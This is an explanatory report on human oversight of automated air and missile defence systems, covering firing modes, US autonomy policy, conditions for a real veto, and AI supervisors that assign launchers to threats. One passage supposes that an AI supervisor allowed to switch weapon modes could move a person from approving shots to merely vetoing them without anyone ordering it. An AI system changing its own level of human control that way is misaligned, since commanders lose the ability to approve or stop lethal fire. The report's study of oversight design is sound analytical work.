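# Human-on-the-loop oversight of AI supervisory systems for automatic defensive fire

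## How air and missile defences decide to fire

An air and missile defence system uses radars, computers and launchers to find and shoot down approaching aircraft, missiles, rockets or drones. Navies mount these systems on warships, and armies place them around cities, airfields and troops. Some can go from first radar contact to firing without waiting for a person to approve the target. A supervisor usually watches and can stop them, an arrangement specialists call human on the loop. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of how much control the crews have in practice, cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems.

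Militaries automated air and missile defence because attacks were getting faster. In the Second World War, gunners on American ships followed each aircraft by hand, through sights that corrected for its movement. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles left less and less time for that. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying Soviet-supplied missiles, and navies began to develop guns that could find and hit a missile by themselves in the last few miles of its flight. One of these, the American Phalanx, first went to sea on a US warship in 1980.

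### From radar contact to damage assessment

An engagement is the firing of a weapon at a particular target. The armed services use different words for the steps leading up to it, but the order hardly varies. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) lists surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapon assignment, firing, and assessment. Suppose a short-range ballistic missile, which coasts along an arc once its motor burns out, is heading for an airfield defended by a battery of Patriot, an American ground-based missile system.

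The crew decides beforehand where to point the radar. A Patriot radar covers a sector rather than the full circle, and an attacker can exploit the gap. As the radar sweeps the sky, the software picks out echoes and uses successive ones to build a track, a record of an object's positions over time, which it displays to the crew. One crew member is responsible for keeping this picture of the sky clear.

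Identification means deciding what an object is and whether it is hostile. The Army divides part of this work into classification, which might label a track as a cruise missile, and discrimination, which distinguishes an attacking aircraft from a decoy. Software measures speed, height and path, and an operator or a higher commander applies the criteria for calling the object hostile. Ballistic missiles are quick to identify because their flight paths are so distinctive that the Army bases its rules for them on trajectory. Aircraft are harder to identify because friend and enemy may fly the same type.

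The computer then predicts where and when the missile will land, and ranks it against any other threats. Most of the human judgement in this step comes before the fighting, when commanders list the places worth defending in order of priority and set a level of protection for each. Next the system pairs the target with a launcher and an interceptor. The number of interceptors it fires depends on a method that the crew or its headquarters has usually chosen in advance. If there is enough time, a battery can fire once, check the result and fire again if the target survives; otherwise it launches two interceptors almost together. Under a heavy attack, gunners with self-guiding weapons such as the shoulder-fired Stinger may fire once at each target and move to the next without checking the result.

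How the system fires depends mostly on its mode. In some modes, a person must give the command. In automatic mode, the system engages every target that meets preset rules unless someone stops it. Much of the crew's contribution therefore comes before launch. After launch, the radar shows whether the incoming missile is still approaching, and either the operator or the software decides whether to fire again.

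### Friend-or-foe transponders

Defences can also check aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF). An IFF set on the ground or on a ship transmits a coded radio query, and a small radio aboard the aircraft, called a transponder, automatically replies in code. Military sets can encrypt the exchange so that an enemy cannot easily imitate it. Airliners carry civil transponders, which reply with an identifying number and usually an altitude.

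A correct reply to a military IFF query is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the aircraft may be neutral, or its transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code. Still, the U.S. Army lists the lack of a proper friendly code as one of the grounds on which a commander may declare an aircraft hostile, along with an actual attack and a threatening posture. The Army prefers what it calls positive identification, which comes from IFF, visual recognition or other sensors. When that isn't available, crews check whether the aircraft is following the routes, heights and times that the airspace plan assigns to friendly flights. Crews usually combine positive identification with these procedural checks.

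Software can merge such evidence before a person sees it. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes a ship's self-defence system that combines radar detections, intercepted electronic emissions and IFF data into one track. The system then recommends an engagement to the operators or, in automatic mode, fires.

### Rules of engagement and weapons control status

Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority about when forces may open fire and when they may continue. In US doctrine the joint force commander, who leads all the services in a theatre, approves them. For air defence they include a weapons control status, which tells units how sure they have to be:

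- **Weapons hold:** units fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority.
- **Weapons tight:** units fire only at targets that they have identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
- **Weapons free:** units may fire at anything that they have not positively identified as friendly.

Crews may fire at an aircraft that nobody can identify under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight". Commanders can set the status separately for different weapons, blocks of airspace or types of aircraft, so a battery may be weapons free against drones and weapons tight against piloted aircraft at the same time.

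Single engagements have their own commands, which the Army calls fire control orders. "Cease fire" stops the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if the equipment allows it, to keep missiles in flight from hitting the target. "Engage hold" exists only for Patriot and for THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude. It blocks a system in automatic mode from engaging one specified target. It is mainly used to prevent a second engagement of a target while the first is still under way, but it shows that a person can take one target out of automatic fire.

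### Four systems and their modes

Bode and Watts divide the settings of air defence systems into manual, in which an operator authorises each launch, and automatic. Some systems also have a semi-automatic setting, in which software does everything up to the launch and a person then fires. These labels are not used consistently. Phalanx crews use "manual" for a mode close to what others would call semi-automatic, because the computer identifies the threat and recommends firing before the operator fires the gun.

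**Phalanx** is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun for the last defence of a ship. Watts and Bode (2021) describe its automatic cycle in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*. The search radar picks up a missile at ten miles, and software starts a track and gives it a priority. A second radar locks on at five miles. The gun opens fire at about two miles and keeps firing until it has destroyed or disabled the missile, then the system turns to the next threat or stops. A version from 1999 added control stations where operators can see and identify small boats and helicopters before the gun fires. *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a chapter of a Leiden dissertation, quotes the US Navy's description of Phalanx as the only close-in weapon in service that performs every step from search to kill assessment autonomously. It is doubtful that Phalanx is the only one,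 since the manufacturer of the Dutch Goalkeeper gun makes much the same claim for Goalkeeper.

Aegis links the radars, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers. Its radar can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy fact file *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). In *The shield of the fleet*, Watermolen (2025) describes a roughly semi-automatic sequence in which operators select a weapon, and software calculates the timing and the point of interception. Crews can automate more of the process with "doctrine statements". *Fire Control Systems*, an undated Navy training text, explains these as instructions that define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions. A crew might write one for fast, low contacts closing on the ship from a given direction, so that Aegis can react to those automatically while people handle the rest.

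**Patriot** has one crewed vehicle, the engagement control station, with three people in it. Watts and Bode quote a Washington think tank's description of the system as nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision left to a person. That fits semi-automatic operation, and it fits aircraft best, because the Army says that Patriot's shots at aircraft are typically controlled by orders from a higher engagement authority, sent by voice and data link. John Hawley, who has researched Patriot and worked on its development, considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part in directly. Much therefore depends on the system telling missiles from aircraft, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets.

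**Iron Dome**, which Israel has operated since 2011, defends towns and other important sites against rockets, artillery and mortars. Its software predicts where each rocket will fall, and the system saves its interceptors for those heading towards populated areas. It reportedly has manual and automatic modes, but accounts of its normal use conflict. The US Department of Defense said in 2020 that a person is always in the loop, while some analysts call the system fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets. In March 2018, Iron Dome fired three salvos in response to heavy machine-gun fire in Gaza, which its sensors had registered as a launch towards an Israeli community. The head of Israel's air defences, General Zvika Haimovich, blamed "system over-sensitivity" and denied any human or technical error. "We had five seconds to decide," he said. This was a false engagement in the usual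 sense, a shot at something that should not have been fired at. It happened even though people took part in the decision, which suggests that human control and full autonomy can differ little in practice.

### Written rules and learned patterns

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, counts Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the systems that have had autonomous functions for decades. Phalanx entered service in 1980, Aegis in 1983 and Patriot in 1985. These dates do not show how often crews have used the autonomous functions. The rules of engagement that govern their use are mostly secret and, as Bode and Watts point out, a force may have an automatic function and leave it off.

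In the older automation, engineers and crews set explicit conditions such as speed, range and heading, and the computer tests each track against them. In machine learning, a program derives patterns from examples instead of using conditions that people have written out. Watermolen reports that Aegis now uses artificial intelligence and machine learning near the start of the sequence to speed up radar processing and filter out background noise, which helps against cheap drones. The article does not describe learned software making the decision to fire. An error in the filter could still affect that decision, because every later step uses the tracks that come out of it.

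Calling other air defence systems "artificial intelligence" explains little about how they work. The US Department of Defense has applied the label to the Iron Dome function that determines whether an incoming round endangers people or buildings, but ordinary software can calculate the path of an unguided rocket using physics. Russian media reported in 2018 that the country's forces had tested a control system "with elements of Artificial Intelligence" for the Pantsir-S1 and S-400 air defences, and in 2020 that front-line Pantsirs had received it. According to unnamed military sources, the software selects the best tactic against an attack. Watts and Bode found no full technical account of the upgrade.

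### From the console to the area air defence commander

Army officers command an American battery and are responsible for its training, position and supplies. The area air defence commander, usually the officer who leads the theatre's air forces, controls its fire.

The console operators work in a fire control element, where a fire control officer manages engagement decisions. The chain of command runs up from there through the battery and battalion, the sector and regional air defence commanders in a large theatre, and the area air defence commander, who answers to the joint force commander. Any of these levels may hold engagement authority, the power to approve a shot, if a superior has delegated it. An Army liaison team works alongside the commander who holds this authority and helps pass down the orders. The Army delegates the decision to the lowest level for guns that shoot at rockets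 and mortar shells, including the land-based Phalanx, because the target would land before a request could travel up the chain.

A unit's relation to its headquarters can take three forms. Under centralised control, the unit asks permission for each engagement. Under decentralised control, the headquarters watches and steps in by exception, much as a supervisor watches an automatic weapon. The Army calls the third form "autonomous operations", which begin when a unit has lost all communication with its headquarters, whatever mode its weapon is in.

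It is harder to trace who has authority to switch a system into automatic mode. The Army sorts its rules of engagement for air defence into six categories: self-defence, how to tell friend from enemy, orders for single targets, weapons control status, which level of command may approve a shot, and how closely a headquarters directs its units. The weapon's own firing mode is not among them. The area air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated power, declares the weapons control status. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, this commander also sets the conditions and limits within which lower control posts may act, and the services normally run weapons such as Phalanx themselves, in coordination with the regional or sector commander. On Aegis, the operators manage the doctrine statements. Most likely, crews change the mode at the console, within limits set by higher command. Under weapons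 hold, for example, a crew could justify automatic fire only as self-defence or on a superior's order.

### The 2021 catalogue of 28 systems

In February 2021 Watts and Bode published a catalogue of automated functions in 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states had operated. It covers 11 short-range systems, 11 that defend a wider area and 6 that intercept ballistic missiles. They chose systems to cover all three types, products of the leading developers of autonomous weapons, and designs from the 1970s onwards. They also chose systems that campaigners had described as unproblematic, including Phalanx and Iron Dome, and the types involved in shooting down three airliners. Because the sample is not random, its totals are weak evidence about air defence as a whole.

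The entries draw entirely on open sources: manufacturers' publicity, defence ministries, think tanks, the press and earlier databases. Each entry gives the system's history, upgrades and automated functions. Where figures were available, it also gives the time from detection to engagement in automatic mode and the number of targets the system can handle at once, as stand-ins for the degree of automation.

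Bode and Watts concluded that short-range systems could track and target fully automatically from the first wave in the late 1970s onward, and that area defences had moved in the same direction in smaller steps. In their view, successive software updates had left operators with minimal but very complex roles. They reported response times of around six seconds for five of the short-range systems and asked whether anyone could deliberate and abort in that time.

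There is stronger evidence about what the machines can do than about how crews use them. Watts and Bode found no response time for Phalanx or Patriot, and for Iron Dome they found only the maker's phrase "quick reaction time". They call their entries indicative. One of the five systems with a six-second response time is the British Rapier. Their entry for it cites a member of the Royal Artillery who said that its surveillance radar automatically sorted friend from enemy, after which the crew switched to manual mode and an operator carried out the engagement.

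## What "human on the loop" means

A system with a human on the loop can fire without approval, but a person can stop it. Suppose air defence software marks a track as hostile and the person at the console does nothing. With a human on the loop, the system fires. With a human in the loop, it holds its fire, because a person must first approve the target. With a human out of the loop, it fires, and nobody can intervene once the system is active.

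If the human doesn't respond, the system therefore holds its fire when the human is in the loop and fires when the human is on it. A distracted person in the loop may let a missile through, while a distracted person on the loop may let the system shoot down an airliner that it has misidentified.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) dates the phrase "human in the loop" to at least 1965, when a review of artificial intelligence for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. "Human on the loop" came later, as automation spread. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of North American Aerospace Defense Command, told US senators that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to one on the loop so that decisions could keep pace with events.

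### The three classes in US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense does not use these phrases in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Even some of its own officers have misunderstood the policy. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, told reporters that department policy required a person to authorise an engagement at some point. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, corrected him in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), writing that neither the directive nor any other department policy contained such a rule.

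The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) instead classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Such a weapon may track targets, rank them and even time the shot by itself, as long as the operator still chooses the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

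| Form of oversight | If the person does nothing | If the person objects in time | Nearest class in the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | No shot | No shot | Semi-autonomous |
| Human on the loop | Shot | No shot | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Human out of the loop | Shot | Shot | Autonomous, without operator supervision |

The department's definition only approximately matches human on the loop. The department counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, so Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under US policy even with an alert sailor watching it. (The department exempts many such defensive weapons from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.) The definition's wording about damage is also less strict than human on the loop, which lets the supervisor veto every shot. A supervisor who stopped a battery after its first false engagement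 and before its second might satisfy the definition, if the department considered the first loss acceptable.

Target groups make it harder to distinguish semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a particular flight of enemy aircraft and lets the system fire at each one, but not if the operator selects only a type of aircraft. By the same reasoning, a battery operates autonomously when its crew sets it to engage anything on a ballistic path, because the crew has chosen only a class of target.

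A group of targets can also change after a human approves an attack on it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written after the White House ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks, which scatter before the swarm arrives. The 2023 text does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one. An air defence crew would face the same uncertainty if it approved fire against a flight of attacking aircraft and the flight then split up among other traffic.

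### Approvals, advance rules and off switches

A veto is a decision to stop one particular shot. The supervisor has to make it within the veto window, which opens when the system indicates that it is going to fire and closes at the last moment a person can still stop the shot. That moment is usually the launch, but it comes later if the crew can stop a missile in flight from hitting its target, as is sometimes possible under the Army's "hold fire" order.

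Approving a shot and vetoing one can look much the same on a console, since each may take a single button press. If the operator does nothing, the weapon fires when the operator has only a veto, but not when it needs approval. C-RAM, the land-based Phalanx, can work with a person in, on or out of the loop, so an engagement that needed approval and one that only allowed a veto may involve the same gun and crew.

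Humans are also involved when they set rules beforehand. Commanders set firing limits, which are the target types, area, period and ammunition within which a system may fire automatically, and Aegis crews write doctrine statements. Brian Cox, a legal scholar whom DiNapoli quotes, argues that the software engineers behind C-RAM make its targeting decisions even when it runs by itself. Their judgement determines which kinds of object the gun will shoot at, but they haven't seen the object now approaching. If a friendly helicopter happens to fit the rule, only someone watching at the time can stop the gun from firing at it.

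People can also switch a system off after it has made a mistake. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, specialists in autonomous weapons, acknowledged in 2015 that the controllers of defensive systems may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement but can stop the system from continuing. DiNapoli compares this kind of oversight to making popcorn in a microwave, where the cook can't control single kernels but can stop the oven when they start to burn. The comparison suits a swarm of cheap drones, where an early error may do little harm, but it fits air defence poorly because the first error may kill everyone on an airliner.

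### Four conditions for a real veto

A supervisor at the console can veto a bad shot only with enough information, enough time, the authority to stop the system, and a control that works. All four conditions have to hold at once, because even a supervisor with a clear display can't stop the system if the switch doesn't work.

To have enough information, the supervisor must know which object the system has selected and why, not just that it is about to fire. The supervisor must also have evidence that could show the selection to be wrong, such as an IFF reply or a flight plan.

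The veto window must be long enough for the supervisor to notice the warning, judge whether the target is right and work the control, and then for the system to respond.

The supervisor at the console needs the authority to stop a shot. If that authority lay several levels up the chain of command, as the authority to approve a shot may, the supervisor would use up the time available for a veto by asking for permission. Even officers who formally have the authority may be reluctant to use it if they expect to be punished for letting a missile through but not for a mistaken shot.

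Finally, the supervisor must be able to block fire on one target while the rest of the defence keeps running, as Patriot's "engage hold" allows. A supervisor who can only shut down the whole battery has a strong reason not to do so during an attack.

The Department of Defense directive covers part of this by requiring displays that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. But it sets no minimum time for a veto, and status feedback is not evidence about the target. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, sets a stricter standard, under which a trained, well-informed person must be accountable for any lethal decision and have enough time to deliberate.

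### Four hard cases

In some engagements the veto window is shorter than human reaction time, so the gun fires before the supervisor can act on the warning. The supervisor is out of the loop for that shot, even though the manual describes the role as on the loop. Human Rights Watch made a similar argument in 2012, when it proposed counting weapons with very limited supervision as out of the loop.

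Requiring approval would not preserve human judgement at that speed. A former C-RAM operator recalled that the human "just presses the button" to authorise the weapon, and said that such brief involvement approaches the limit of what people can react to. An approval rule would stop the gun from firing if nobody pressed the button, but in an attack that might let the shell land. If the crew instead switches the gun to automatic mode, that is the last real decision a person makes. Protecting friendly aircraft then depends on the firing limits and on when the crew chooses to switch.

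A supervisor with plenty of time to stop a shot may still see only what the machine reports. If the software mistakes a friendly jet for a missile, the screen shows a missile's symbol and predicted point of impact, because the display uses the same faulty track as the launcher. The supervisor could stop the shot but sees no reason to. The veto then helps only if the supervisor has evidence from outside the system, such as a radio call about a friendly jet due on that path.

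In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Annett and Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that passive monitoring is insufficient for supervised autonomy. They propose that operators be able to question the machine's output and that a person be required to review it at fixed points. They base this on how people and machines divide work and give no measurements. Experimental evidence on how well people monitor automation is covered later in this report, but even a vigilant operator can't see an error that the display hides.

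The directive allows for networked defences in which the weapon stands some distance from the base it protects, and the supervisor may be far from the weapon. If the data link to the supervisor fails and the weapon keeps selecting targets, the human is then out of the loop. The Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure, and it defines operator-supervised weapons as ones whose operators can intervene even when the weapon fails. Together, these definitions imply that a weapon that keeps selecting targets after losing its supervisor is no longer operator-supervised.

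Making the weapon stop when the link drops would prevent it from firing unsupervised, but it would also let an attacker disable the defence by jamming the link. A crew beside the weapon can supervise it without the link. For example, a Patriot battery that has lost contact with its headquarters still has a crew in the control station who can stop a launch.

Losing the link matters much less once a person has chosen the target. Just Security describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone that could pursue a target its operator had already selected even if the link failed, though the operator could no longer call it back.

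The fourth case is a weapon that could act alone, but whose users don't let it. Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can find and track targets and coordinate attacks with one another. The company has advertised them with an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when an Altius has found a possible target, the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. If the operator does nothing, the drone doesn't attack, so in that use the human is in the loop.

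The label describes how people are using the weapon, so a drone or a missile battery can change category without any change to its hardware. If the software waits for approval, the weapon reliably holds fire when nobody responds. But if only a written order keeps the crew from selecting a more automatic setting, a commander under pressure can quickly withdraw that order. The Department of Defense partly guards against this by considering every mode in which it intends a weapon to operate. When it decides whether a senior review is necessary, it counts a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous.

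### The case for dropping the loop

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks that cases like these have made the vocabulary useless and that the Department of Defense should stop relying on it. His first complaint is that nobody can say where the loop begins and ends. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance, which the car controls while the driver watches. An air defence crew that switched on automatic mode could similarly say it was in the loop for the night's defence but on the loop for each shot.

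He also objects that the words set no standard for what the person contributes. Someone who understands the target and someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on are both in the loop. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, three American law professors, listed nine roles that a human in the loop can play, from correcting errors to being a "warm body" who preserves a job.

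The term "human on the loop" also draws attention to the operator and away from the people who built the system. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The sailors had the authority to steer but could not use it effectively, because control had accidentally passed from one steering station to another and they were confused about who had it.

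DiNapoli's last objection is that loop terminology defines people by their position relative to a machine, when the machine should be subordinate to them. This objection is about emphasis and is weaker than the others.

He proposes dropping the loop and asking instead whether people can "understand and shape" what a system does. They can do this by designing and testing it, by taking part in its operation, or by overseeing it, and less involvement at one stage calls for more at another. He compares this to a father who can let his own well-taught child walk ahead in the park but may need to grab the hand of a neighbour's child near the road. On this view, C-RAM can be under meaningful control even when it fires by itself, because engineers have set its limits and tested it. He says his argument applies equally to missile defence.

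Much of this is right, and the four conditions for a veto exist because "on the loop" describes the supervisor's position but not the quality of the supervision. But the vocabulary still distinguishes who must act for a shot to happen, which DiNapoli's test leaves open. His cruise control problem largely disappears if the loop always means one engagement, a weapon fired at a particular target. The crew that switched on automatic mode is then on the loop, whatever it decided earlier. Every designer has to decide what the system will do if the supervisor is dead, distracted or cut off, and a general commitment to human control does not settle that.

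The trade between stages also has limits. Testing reduces the errors that testers thought to look for, but a supervisor is there partly to handle aircraft that nobody anticipated, so extra testing can't fully replace the supervisor. DiNapoli keeps the old distinction in practice, describing human involvement in operation as roughly "human in the loop" and oversight as "human on the loop". Annett and Giordano likewise treat command as a joint product of people and machines at every stage, but they still call for compulsory human-in-the-loop checkpoints when a situation escalates past set thresholds.

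### Human judgment and human control

Governments and campaigners use two main phrases when they argue about how much human involvement to require. The United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", and its directive requires designers to leave room for that judgment when a weapon is used. The other phrase, "meaningful human control", entered the international debate in 2014 through a briefing paper by Article 36, a British campaign group, for a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons.

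The American phrase is deliberately flexible. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement that the right level of judgement changes with the setting, and the directive never defines "appropriate". Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, shows why one level would not suit every battle. As a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised fire on the wrong location when all the reports agreed, and two Rangers were wounded. He still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace. Air defence often fits that description, but less well when airliners and friendly jets are in the air during an attack.

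The drawback of this flexibility is that a commander can exercise judgement before the fighting, by choosing the firing limits and switching on automatic mode, and the department might call that appropriate even if nobody could stop any shots afterwards.

States have not agreed on a definition of meaningful human control either, but most proposed definitions are more demanding. DiNapoli compares four, from Article 36, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Center for a New American Security, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (a group of scholars). All except the Center's require that a person be able to intervene. The scholars' definition also requires "sufficient time for deliberation on the nature of the target".

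DiNapoli considers the demand for intervention too narrow and inconsistent with what states do, since at least 30 of them use autonomous or semi-autonomous defences. But those defences usually have a supervisor who can stop them, so they conflict with the demand only if it requires the supervisor to be able to act before the first wrong shot. The Red Cross has left open whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when the weapon selects and attacks its target.

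The United States has repeatedly rejected "control" as a standard. In a 2018 working paper it often wrote of "manual control", as if control meant operating the weapon by hand. In 2024 it told the United Nations that the aim was for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. DiNapoli replies that this amounts to control, which is true under his own broad definition.

Judgement and control are still different, because a person forms a judgement, while control is the effect the person has on the weapon. A supervisor may correctly recognise a friendly jet but be a second too late to stop the weapon, which is judgement without control, or may have control but use it without judgement by stopping a launch at random.

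The two standards can give different results for a Phalanx in automatic mode whose veto window is too short for anyone to use. It could meet the American standard if a commander had sensibly decided that the ship needed automatic fire and no friendly aircraft were near. It could also meet DiNapoli's version of meaningful human control, based on its design and testing. It would fail the scholars' version because nobody has time to deliberate about the target.

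## AI supervisors and the limited systems beneath them

A Phalanx gun carries its own radar and computer. Larger defences spread these parts over many miles, and armies increasingly join them in a network so that one battery can fire at a target that another battery's radar is tracking. Such a network needs a way to assign targets to launchers. An AI supervisor is software that makes these assignments, chooses weapons and changes the modes of the equipment beneath it. That equipment consists of limited subsystems, each with one bounded task, such as tracking targets, classifying them or guiding an interceptor.

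An AI supervisor does not have to use machine learning. Much of its work is arithmetic that engineers could have written down decades ago. A person needs a way to stop the supervisor whether or not it uses machine learning.

### Three layers of authority

The U.S. Army plans to organise the Indirect Fire Protection Capability, one of its new ground-based defences, in platoons that show the layers on a small scale. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, a platoon will have four launchers, a Sentinel radar and an engagement operations centre, where soldiers watch the air picture and direct fire. The radar and launchers are limited subsystems. The coordinating software runs in the centre, and the soldiers there answer to higher commanders.

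The table sets out a division of authority in which people would set the limits on firing. This division is a model for comparing systems, and real systems may differ from it.

| Layer | May decide | Must pass upward | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited subsystem | How to do its own task, such as which radar echoes belong to one track | Its result, how uncertain that result is, and any faults | Its task, or the output of other subsystems |
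| AI supervisor | Which reports concern the same object, which threat comes first, which launcher takes it | Planned engagements, conflicting evidence, and any decision outside its authority | The firing limits, the criteria for calling an object hostile, or its own authority |
| Human commanders | What to defend first, the firing limits, and whether to stop a shot | Whatever their superiors have reserved for themselves | The law, and rules of engagement from higher authority |

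Reports can easily lose information about uncertainty as they pass from a limited system to the AI supervisor and then to a person. If a classifier scores an object as 55% likely to be a cruise missile and 40% likely to be a fighter jet but reports only "cruise missile", neither the AI supervisor nor the person overseeing it can tell how uncertain that label is.

An AI supervisor's control over modes also needs care. Switching a radar from a wide search to a narrow one is routine, but switching a gun from semi-automatic to automatic mode means that a person no longer has to approve fire and can only veto it. A supervisor with permission to make both changes could move a person from in the loop to on the loop without anyone having ordered it.

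### Matching three threats to two launchers

Engineers call the supervisor's central calculation weapon-target assignment. Suppose a ballistic missile, a cruise missile and a drone are approaching a base with two launchers, and each launcher has time for one shot. The numbers below are invented. Each harm score depends on what the threat would hit and on the priorities that commanders set beforehand.

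| Threat | Harm if it gets through | Chance of a hit, long-range launcher | Chance of a hit, short-range launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cruise missile | 6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Drone | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The software searches for the assignment of launchers to threats that minimizes the total expected harm, Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ). Here Vᵢ is the harm from threat i, pᵢⱼ is the chance that launcher j hits it, and the product over the launchers firing at that threat is the chance that they all miss.

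If nobody fires, the expected harm is 18. If each launcher acts alone and picks the shot that prevents the most harm, both fire at the ballistic missile. That leaves an expected harm of 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 from the ballistic missile, 6 from the cruise missile and 2 from the drone, for a total of 9. A supervisor that compares all nine possible assignments gives the ballistic missile to the long-range launcher and the cruise missile to the short-range one. The expected harm falls to 2 + 1.8 + 2 = 5.8, but the drone gets through because the software assigned no launcher to it.

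People still strongly influence the plan through the scores. If the drone is heading for the base's only radar and a commander has scored that loss at 6 instead of 2, the best plan assigns the short-range launcher to the drone and lets the cruise missile through. Ten launchers and twenty threats allow about ten trillion possible assignments, too many to check by hand, so practical software uses shortcuts to find a good plan quickly.

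Suppose the "cruise missile" is really a friendly jet. The software assigns the short-range launcher to it exactly as before, and the arithmetic is correct. With the right label, that launcher would have fired at the drone, so the mistake endangers the jet and also lets the drone through. The formula has no term for hitting a friendly aircraft, but a designer could add one. If the software allowed a one-in-ten chance that the object was a friendly jet, and counted the loss of the jet as 50, the expected benefit of firing at it would drop from 4.2 to about 0.3. That is less than the 1.6 from firing at the drone, so the software would assign the launcher to the drone instead. This works only if the classifier sends the software its uncertainty along with the label.

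### Recommending a shot and ordering one

The software may show an assignment on a soldier's screen as a recommendation or send it to the launcher as an order. The calculation can be identical in both cases, and the only difference may be a configuration setting.

A person must approve the shot if the message is held on the screen, but can only veto the shot if the message goes straight to the launcher. Buyers can't rely on makers' phrases such as "decision support" and "automated fire control" to know which arrangement they are getting.

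A recommendation can still largely determine the decision. An officer who sees only the top-ranked plan can accept or refuse it, but can't tell whether another plan ranked almost as high, or why. If refusing means working out another assignment unaided during an attack, most officers will probably accept.

### Three places to put the human

Suppose a friendly jet is returning to base low and fast, with a failed transponder, along a corridor that the airspace plan reserves for returning aircraft. The radar tracks it correctly. The classifier scores "cruise missile" slightly higher than "fighter jet", and the AI supervisor assigns a launcher to the jet.

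One arrangement puts a person over each subsystem. The radar operator sees an accurate track and has no reason to object. The person watching the classifier has the best chance of catching the error, because that console shows the near-tie between labels. A launcher crew with a camera might recognise the jet if it comes close enough. But this arrangement takes a lot of people, and each sees only part of the situation. The classifier's operator may not know that a launcher is about to fire, and the launcher crew may not know that the label was doubtful.

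Three people also catch fewer such errors if they share data. If each of them independently missed half of the errors, all three would miss only one in eight. But if all three consoles display the same "cruise missile" symbol, whatever misleads one person will probably mislead the others, and the share of errors that all three miss rises towards one in two.

In another arrangement, one person oversees only the AI supervisor. This person can see the whole defence, and might notice that the missile has no plausible launch point, or that a jet due on that route vanished just as the missile appeared there. But they can no longer see the near-tie unless the software has kept a record of it. Merging data can also make the error look better supported. When two radars agree on where an object is, the track becomes more accurate, but their agreement adds no evidence about what the object is.

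The same problem affects headquarters. Williams (2026), in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, explains that the U.S. Army's new command system merges data from many sensors into a single air picture for soldiers at all levels. This helps them coordinate because they no longer argue over which track is whose. But a senior officer looking at the same picture is not an independent check on its labels.

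In the remaining arrangement, a person still oversees the AI supervisor, and a separate fixed limit is added between the supervisor and the launchers. The limit might block automatic fire into the return corridor unless a person approves the shot. The supervisor cannot change the limit, and ideally the console operator cannot change it without a second person's agreement.

Whether the limit saves the jet depends on the data it uses. A rule against automatic fire at piloted aircraft would allow the shot, because the jet is labelled a cruise missile. A rule based on position would block the shot whatever the label, unless the radar had the position wrong. But an enemy who learns where the corridor is can send missiles along it, so commanders have to move it from time to time. The position rule also doesn't protect a damaged jet that takes a short cut home outside the corridor, so that pilot's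 safety depends on a person who can meet the conditions for a real veto.

The fixed limit still looks like the best of the three against this error, because it can stop the shot even when nobody notices anything wrong. Having a person supervise every subsystem would add some protection, but armies are trying to use fewer people in air defence.

### The Army's Integrated Battle Command System

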